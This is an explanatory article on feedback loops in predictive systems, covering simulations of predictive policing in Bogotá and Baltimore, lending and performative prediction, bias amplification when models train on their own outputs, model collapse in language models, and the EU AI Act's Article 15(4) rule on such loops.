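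*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tested the proposal in a simulation of Bogotá, Colombia. The city's chamber of commerce asks about 10,000 residents whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. In the first half of 2014, the share of victims who told the police ranged from 13% to 33% across 19 districts.

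Akpinar and colleagues generated six years of artificial crimes with a model similar to PredPol's, matching the totals to each district's population and victimisation rate. They then deleted crimes at random according to each district's reporting rate. They trained one forecasting model on all the crimes and another on only the reported ones. Each day for 189 days, each model picked the 50 squares, each a kilometre wide, with the highest predicted crime. They repeated the simulation 50 times.

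The model given complete data placed about the right number of hot spots in each district. The model given only reported crimes shifted hot spots towards districts where victims report more often. In Usaquén, where 13% of victims reported, it predicted on average 20.4% of the true number of hot spots, compared with 126.1% in Kennedy, where 28% reported.

Akpinar and colleagues also measured how much true crime a square needed before the model picked it. With complete data, the threshold was about 0.5 crimes a day in districts that regularly had hot spots. This figure is low because the simulation used one fortieth of the city's population.

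| District | Victims who reported | Crimes a day needed for a hot spot |
|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 13% | 0.62 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 15% | 0.73 |
| Kennedy | 28% | 0.27 |
| Puente Aranda | 32% | 0.32 |

A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe therefore needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy. A simple moving average of past crimes gave similar results, which suggests that the cause is the data, not PredPol's formula. The errors did not follow wealth in any simple way, since Usaquén is among the city's richest districts.

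Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* that this simulation includes no patrols that add to the records. It therefore shows a lasting bias without a feedback loop. Training on reports alone can stop patrols from inflating their own data but can still send them to the wrong places.

Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct the forecasts by dividing each one by the district's exact reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots in each district closer to the truth but often put them in the wrong squares. In Engativá, the crime threshold appeared to be further from the correct one than without rescaling.

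Rescaling can mislead because chance affects how many crimes are reported in each square. Suppose two squares in Usaquén each have 15 crimes. At a reporting rate of 13%, police would expect about two reports from each, but they might get four from one and none from the other. Rescaling would then give estimates of 31 crimes and zero. Reporting rates can also differ within a district, and measuring them would require a separate survey for each of hundreds of squares. And most surveys record where victims live, which may not be where the crimes happened.

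Das, Banerjee and Sun (2025), in *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data*, developed a more elaborate correction for a similar Bogotá simulation. Their method generates complete sets of crimes, deletes some according to the district reporting rates, and adjusts the crime model until the result resembles the reported data. Across 27 versions of the simulation, it identified on average about 75% of the ten squares with the highest expected number of crime reports. Because that score is based on reported crime, it does not show that the method finds the squares with the most crime. The method also requires known reporting rates.

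Those rates may depend on policing. Akpinar and colleagues cite research in Milwaukee which found that residents, especially in Black neighbourhoods, became less likely to report crime after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man. Heavy patrols could also reduce an area's reports by making residents less willing to call, or increase them by making it easier to call. In either case, reported incidents would be part of the loop.

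## How far does the warning carry beyond the two-area model?

The urn model has two areas, one officer and crime rates that never change. Semsar and colleagues simulated a whole city, using 300 days of real crime records from Baltimore, starting in January 2019. Each day, an algorithm divided 40 or 400 officers among the city's neighbourhoods. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting each crime in their neighbourhood, so one officer found half the crimes on average, two found 75% and three found 87.5%. The detected crimes then joined the records used for the next day's forecast.

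The study compared PredPol with hot-spot mapping, an older method that smooths recorded crimes into a map of crime density. One version of hot-spot mapping used only the past month's records, and the other used all records back to January 2018. Semsar and colleagues varied the number of officers, the types of crime (all types or only aggravated assault) and whether residents also reported 40% of crimes. They ran each of the eight resulting settings 20 times.

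PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight settings, but on the final day, hot-spot mapping with the longer records was the most accurate method in six settings. The table shows how often inequality grew during the simulation. The first row covers both the number of officers in each neighbourhood and the ratio of officers to crimes.

| Settings in which the gap grew | PredPol | Hot-spot mapping, one month | Hot-spot mapping, longer records |
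|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between neighbourhoods | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Racial gap in patrol share | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Racial gap in patrols relative to crime | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Switching from predictive software to ordinary hot-spot maps would therefore not remove the feedback loop. PredPol still distributed patrols the most evenly on average in most settings, although the inequality in its patrols usually grew faster.

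The racial gap shrank only where patrols had at first favoured one group of neighbourhoods and were drifting towards the other. A longer run might have shown the gap closing and then reopening in the opposite direction. Real crime also moves around a city, and new reports can draw patrols away from an established hot spot. Semsar and colleagues therefore expect amplification to come and go.

When the simulations included all types of crime, patrols in most settings drifted towards White neighbourhoods, unlike in Lum and Isaac's Oakland simulation. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations, and PredPol drifted towards them when the data covered only aggravated assault.

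The study assumed the city's records included every crime, gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate and ignored deterrence. All eight of its settings included the feedback, so seasonal changes in crime could explain part of the drift. Semsar and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Chapman and colleagues that compared results with and without feedback. Chapman's team ran PredPol on artificial crimes scattered at random and sent police to the ten top-ranked areas. Hot spots formed within 48 days, but none formed when the researchers removed the feedback.

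### Hidden outcomes and changed outcomes

Many other systems influence their own training data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews several types of feedback loop, including two that are easy to confuse. A decision can hide an outcome, as when a bank rejects an applicant and never learns whether that person would have repaid. A prediction can also change an outcome, as when a bank charges more interest to a borrower it predicts is risky and the higher payments cause a default.

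A mistaken estimate can last indefinitely if the decisions based on it prevent anyone from observing the outcomes that would correct it. Suppose a lender approves any group whose estimated default rate is below 20%. Two groups each have a true rate of 10%, but the lender's early data put one at 5% and the other at 30%. It lends to the first group, sees more defaults than it expected and corrects the estimate. It never lends to the second group, so the 30% estimate remains. The same problem arises in hiring and in parole, where a board cannot observe whether a prisoner it kept in custody would have reoffended.

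A lender doesn't see whether rejected applicants would have repaid, just as police don't see crime in a map square they never visit. However, the lender's mistake doesn't necessarily grow, because lenders normally divide defaults by the number of loans, while the urn model counts crimes without dividing by visits. The lender could also approve a few rejected applicants at random to learn how often they default, though some of those loans would go bad.

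When a prediction changes outcomes, collecting more cases is not enough. If a lender's high interest rates caused some defaults, inverse-probability weighting would still count them, because they really happened. The lender needs to know whether the same borrowers would have defaulted at another rate. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues suggest predicting default separately for each interest rate, although borrowers may also change their behaviour to suit the model.

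Recommendation systems change outcomes too, since people click on what the software ranks highly. In medicine, a prediction that a patient will die can lead doctors to withdraw treatment, which makes the prediction come true. Acting on a prediction can also make it false. A hospital that predicts a patient will return may arrange extra care that prevents the return, and drivers who follow a forecast of the fastest route can jam that route.

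A single system can combine several of these effects. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that uses credit scores to decide on loans. A rejected applicant may apply elsewhere, and each new credit check lowers their score and their chance of approval next time. Policing also combines two effects, because patrols deter some crimes where they go and leave crimes elsewhere undiscovered.

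Performative prediction is the study of predictions that change the data or outcomes they are about. Kehrenberg and colleagues trace the field to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower error when each is tested on the data it produces. Neither property implies the other, and a stable model can be badly wrong. In an urn model updated only with discovered incidents, sending every patrol to one area is stable because all new records then come from that area.

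Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Performative Learning Theory* that changing a population makes it harder to guarantee what a model has learned about it. They illustrate this with German records of job seekers. If a job centre gives training to people at high risk of long-term unemployment, more of them should find work. But as the centre assigns more people to training, the guaranteed limit on the model's error becomes looser.

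### Models trained on their own outputs

Some models supply their own training labels. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of a program that tags photographs. Users post photos with the program's tags, and the developer later collects those photos to train a new version. These tags can be false, unlike the police records in the urn model, which are accurate.

Suppose a set of photos shows twice as many nurses as doctors, and nothing in the images distinguishes them. A program that always chooses the likelier tag will tag everyone as a nurse. It will be right two thirds of the time, but the next training set will contain too many nurses. A program that tags a random two thirds as nurses will preserve the original proportion, although only about 56% of its tags will be correct. The two patrol rules in the two-neighbourhood example differed in the same way.

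Taori and Hashimoto proved a limit on how far such a bias can grow. Each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model, and the developer retrains on all the data so far. If the bias in a model's outputs always stays within a fixed error of the bias in its training data, the total amplification is at most

(m + k)/m × that error

The amplification is at most five times the error when the model labels 80% of new examples, and at most twice the error when it labels half, however many rounds follow. Outputs that behave like random samples from the training data keep the error small, which limits the amplification.

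Three experiments broadly supported this:

- **Animal pictures:** Half of the images showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share that the model labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points with 80% model-labelled additions and 0.3 points with 50%. Accuracy improved because the training set had grown tenfold.
- **Photos of people:** In activities where about 70% of the people were labelled female, the first model already predicted female 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% with 80% model-labelled additions and 95% with 50%. Most of the distortion therefore came before any feedback.
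- **Text:** GPT-2, an early language model, completed sentences for 13 rounds. With a method close to random sampling, the average number of quotation marks, a rough measure of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6. With beam search, which looks for the likeliest text, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7.

The increase under beam search exceeded the predicted limit. Taori and Hashimoto had estimated the error from the first model alone, and later models could exceed that estimate. They reduced the final figure to 0.8 by training GPT-2 for five times as long, which made its outputs more like samples but also made it far worse at predicting new text.

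In all three experiments, the models did not influence which images or prompts they received. They could mislabel a case, but unlike a patrol forecast, they could not keep a whole category of cases from being observed.

### When retraining settles

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a more hopeful account of feedback and names Ensign and colleagues among the researchers whose worries it addresses. Hardt assumes that part of each outcome, called the stable signal, does not depend on the model. For a video site that predicts how long people will watch, the stable signal might be the quality of the video. The rest of the watch time depends on the prediction, because the site displays videos with high predictions more prominently.

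For each video, retraining changes the prediction f according to this rule:

next f = (αf* + βf) / (1 + δ)

Here f* is the stable signal, α is its strength and β is the strength of the feedback. δ is a penalty that the developer adds during training to discourage large predictions. Unless it starts at its final value, the prediction converges only if β is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. It then settles at

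αf* / (1 + δ − β)

Suppose the signal αf* is 0.1 and the feedback β is 1.2. Without a penalty, a prediction that starts at zero becomes 0.1, then 0.22, then 0.364. After ten rounds it is about 2.6, and it grows without limit. With a penalty of 0.5, the prediction settles at 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33, and its distance from that value shrinks by a fifth each round.

That is more than three times the signal, but the ranking of videos can still be right. Suppose a second video has a signal of only 0.05, and the site initially predicts 1 for it and 0 for the better video. With the same feedback and penalty, the better video's prediction overtakes the weaker one's at the ninth retraining. Hardt also shows that rescaling all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round can recover the right ranking, however strong the positive feedback is.

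The ranking is reliable only if feedback is equally strong for every video. With a penalty of 0.5, a video with a signal of 0.10 and feedback of 1.0 settles at 0.20. A video with a weaker signal of 0.08 but stronger feedback of 1.2 settles at about 0.27 and ranks higher.

If the signal and feedback stay constant, the developer can calculate both from two successive retrainings. In the earlier example with a penalty, the prediction rises from zero to 0.067 and then to 0.12. The second increase is 0.8 times the first, and multiplying 0.8 by 1.5 gives a feedback of 1.2. Subtracting the feedback's contribution leaves a signal of 0.1. This calculation assumes unlimited data, and it can fail if viewers' tastes change between rounds.

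Hardt's theorem does not contradict the urn model because it assumes that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data, even if deployment makes some kinds rare. Under that assumption, and with unlimited data, a model that predicts crimes per patrol visit could learn the correct rate even in an area with 1% of the patrols. The theorem does not cover an area that officers never visit.

The urn also uses a different quantity, the number of crimes recorded in each area. When all records are discovered incidents, this number is proportional to the area's share of patrols, so it isn't a stable signal. Suppose a department divides each month's patrols in proportion to the previous month's discovered incidents. If the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, the ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by 10% a month. Starting from an even split, B has 90% of the patrols after two years, far sooner than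 in an urn that keeps every old record.

Reported incidents provide a stable signal, but retraining will preserve any lasting bias in it, such as a difference in reporting rates between areas.

### Training on generated text

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models, which predict the next word and may train on text that earlier models wrote. If 90% of each new training set comes from the latest model and 10% is real text, each retraining removes 10% of the remaining difference between the model and the real text. After 22 rounds, about a tenth of the original difference remains. If all the text comes from the model, the difference stays the same.

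Yet Hardt cites two 2024 papers, by Shumailov and colleagues and by Alemohammad and colleagues, as evidence that repeated training on generated data can make models degenerate, a problem researchers call model collapse. Their findings are compatible with Hardt's calculation because it assumes unlimited data in which every context still appears, whereas a finite sample can miss rare material. If a phrase makes up one in 1,000 items, a random sample of 1,000 items has a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained only on that sample may never produce the phrase again, just as a colour cannot return to the urn once its last ball is gone.

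Real data can bring such phrases back. Hardt cites work from the same year by Bertrand and colleagues and by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, which found that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilise training. Keeping the original real text helps stop a model from getting worse, but in Hardt's calculation the model improves only if fresh real text keeps arriving.

Keeping all the generated text slows this improvement. Suppose 20% of the text added each round is real. If the developer discards earlier data, the model's error halves in about three rounds. If the developer keeps everything, each new batch is a smaller part of the total, and the number of rounds must eventually grow 32-fold for each halving of the error. The urn's old records slow its correction in the same way.

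### The EU's rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act deals directly with these loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they enter use. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must address any such loops with "appropriate mitigation measures".

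These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set a starting date of 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, developers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The rule would therefore apply to an existing police forecasting program by then, but only if the Act classes it as high-risk.

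Article 15(4) does not specify which measures, such as random patrols or a minimum share of real data, are adequate. Technical standards could provide more detail, but they are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, on quality management.
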